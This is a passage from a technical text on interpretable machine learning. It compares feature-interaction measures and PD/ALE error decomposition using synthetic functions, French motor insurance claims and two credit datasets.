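
A measure can rank pairs wrongly because the model has learned the wrong function or because the measure describes the model badly. Testing the measure on the true function, as Oh did and as Heiß and colleagues did for SAILS, removes the model's error. Applying several measures to one fitted model keeps that error the same for all of them. In Gao and Sun's results, the choice of model mattered more than the choice among the leading measures, which exclude H. Changing the model from XGBoost to a neural network raised energy's recall by 0.07, while changing from energy to Tree SHAP on the same XGBoost models lowered recall by only 0.01.

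Heiß and colleagues split the error of PD and ALE curves into four parts:

- Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over models trained on many samples.
- Model variance is the variation between those models.
- Estimation bias is a systematic error in calculating the curve of a given model, for example when some ALE intervals contain no rows.
- Estimation variance comes from the particular rows used to calculate the curve.

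They measured these parts by repeatedly drawing new data from known functions and refitting the models. One function was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂. For a tuned XGBoost model with 1,250 rows, the PD curve of x₁ had a mean squared error of 0.301 on held-out data, and bias accounted for 96% of it. PD has no estimation bias on held-out data, so this bias comes from the model, which predicts poorly where the correlated features leave no data. PD uses those predictions. Increasing the data to 10,000 rows only reduced the error to 0.180, while the error for ALE was 0.005 at that size.

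On Friedman's benchmark, where the features are independent, the balance was different. Heiß and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in the curve for x₁ came from differences between models:

| Curve | Calculated on | Total variance | Share from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | all 1,250 training rows | 0.022 | 96% |
| PD | 250 held-out rows | 0.028 | 86% |
| ALE | all 1,250 training rows | 0.034 | 68% |
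| ALE | 250 held-out rows | 0.094 | 21% |

Sampling more rows would hardly help with PD, because nearly all the variance comes from training. The main problem with ALE is a small held-out set, since the calculation divides 250 rows among 100 grid points.

The bias from reusing training rows was negligible even for deliberately overfitted models. Cross-validation avoids that bias and still uses every row. It trains five models, calculates each model's curve on the fifth of the data left out of its training, and averages the five curves. This cut the variance of the PD curve from 0.086 to 0.046 for the overfitted XGBoost model but made little difference for the tuned one.

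These results cover single-feature curves, two types of model and no more than seven features. Model variance should affect interaction scores more than it affects these curves, because the scores are squared. Averaging a pair's interaction over several models before squaring it should help for the same reason that cross-validation does, but Heiß and colleagues did not test this.

### French motor insurance

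The true interactions in real data are unknown, so Gao and Sun used three indirect checks: agreement with earlier analyses, replication in a second model and better predictions on new data. Their largest dataset contains 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine features, and therefore 36 feature pairs. They used XGBoost to predict the number of claims and measured interactions on the logarithm of the claim rate. They repeated the analysis on five random splits of the data.

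LENS kept 11 pairs in at least four of the five splits. Two earlier actuarial analyses, by Schelldorfer and Wüthrich and by Havrylenko and Heger, each reported five interactions. Two pairs appear in both, so together they reported eight different pairs, all of which are among the 11. A random choice of 11 pairs would include all eight about once in 180,000 tries. However, the analyses used the same public data, so their agreement does not show that the interactions exist in another insurer's portfolio.

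Havrylenko and Heger found their five pairs by selecting those with a nonzero H in a boosted model. H can evidently give useful results when there are only a few features and all of them affect the outcome.

The next table gives each pair's strength as a share of the standard deviation of the predictions, and the share of its pattern that a second model reproduced. Both are averages over the five splits. The bonus–malus level is a score that rises after claims and falls in years without them.

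| Pair | Strength | Share reproduced | Splits that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age and brand | 0.247 | 90% | 5 |
| Driver age and bonus–malus | 0.141 | 62% | 5 |
| Vehicle age and region | 0.105 | 10% | 0 |
| Bonus–malus and region | 0.093 | 20% | 1 |
| Brand and fuel type | 0.031 | 99% | 5 |

In the first split, most of the strongest interaction comes from new cars of one brand, B12. Their predicted claim rate is 2.3 times what the main effects imply, or 2.0 times in the second model. The raw data show the same pattern. New B12 cars had 0.45 claims a year, whereas the other brands' new cars had between 0.10 and 0.19, and B12 cars that were no longer new had only 0.08.

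Vehicle age and region form the fourth-strongest pair on average, but the second model never reproduced more than 21% of the pattern. Most of this interaction comes from new cars, for which each model learned a separate correction in every region. Each model's training data included only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region, and in most regions the two models' corrections did not match. An analyst who selected the five strongest pairs in each split would have included this one in four of the five splits.

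Earlier studies also differ on the regional pairs. Havrylenko and Heger's neural network ranked several of them highly, and their selection procedure recommended the pair of bonus–malus and region, which LENS kept in only one split.

Gao and Sun then added the selected pairs to an additive model and measured its error on new policies. LENS kept 12 pairs on average, and these gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36. Choosing the same number of pairs by energy alone gave about 71%, and did worse than LENS in every split. The two lists had been equally accurate on the synthetic functions, so synthetic benchmarks can make a ranking look more reliable than it is on real data, where some of the strongest patterns are noise.

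Even with all 36 pairs, the additive model closed only half of the gap to XGBoost. Interactions among three or more features may be one reason, but the pair terms were also crude, since each was a fixed table multiplied by a coefficient. In *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025) used the French motor data to train a network that combines features only in pairs. It predicted better than several networks without this restriction, which suggests that the crude pair terms explain at least part of the remaining gap.

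### Two credit datasets

The other two datasets contain 10,459 credit applications (HELOC) and 30,000 credit card holders (UCI credit). Each has 23 features and therefore 253 feature pairs. XGBoost predicted no better than an additive model on either dataset, so there was little interaction to measure.

| Pairs added to the additive model | HELOC: pairs | HELOC: log loss | UCI credit: pairs | UCI credit: log loss |
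|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5508 | 0 | 0.4312 |
| LENS list | 2.0 | 0.5508 | 5.2 | 0.4303 |
| Ten strongest by energy | 10 | 0.5518 | 10 | 0.4303 |
| All | 253 | 0.5915 | 253 | 0.4421 |

Lower values are better. Adding every pair made the predictions clearly worse, while adding only the pairs on the short lists made little or no difference. The selected pairs changed from split to split. On average, two HELOC lists shared only 5% of their combined pairs, and two UCI credit lists shared 21%. Only one pair, the latest repayment status and the latest bill amount, appeared in all five UCI credit lists. A ranking would still have put some pair first in every split, so an analyst who looked at only one split could easily have mistaken an unstable result for a reliable one.
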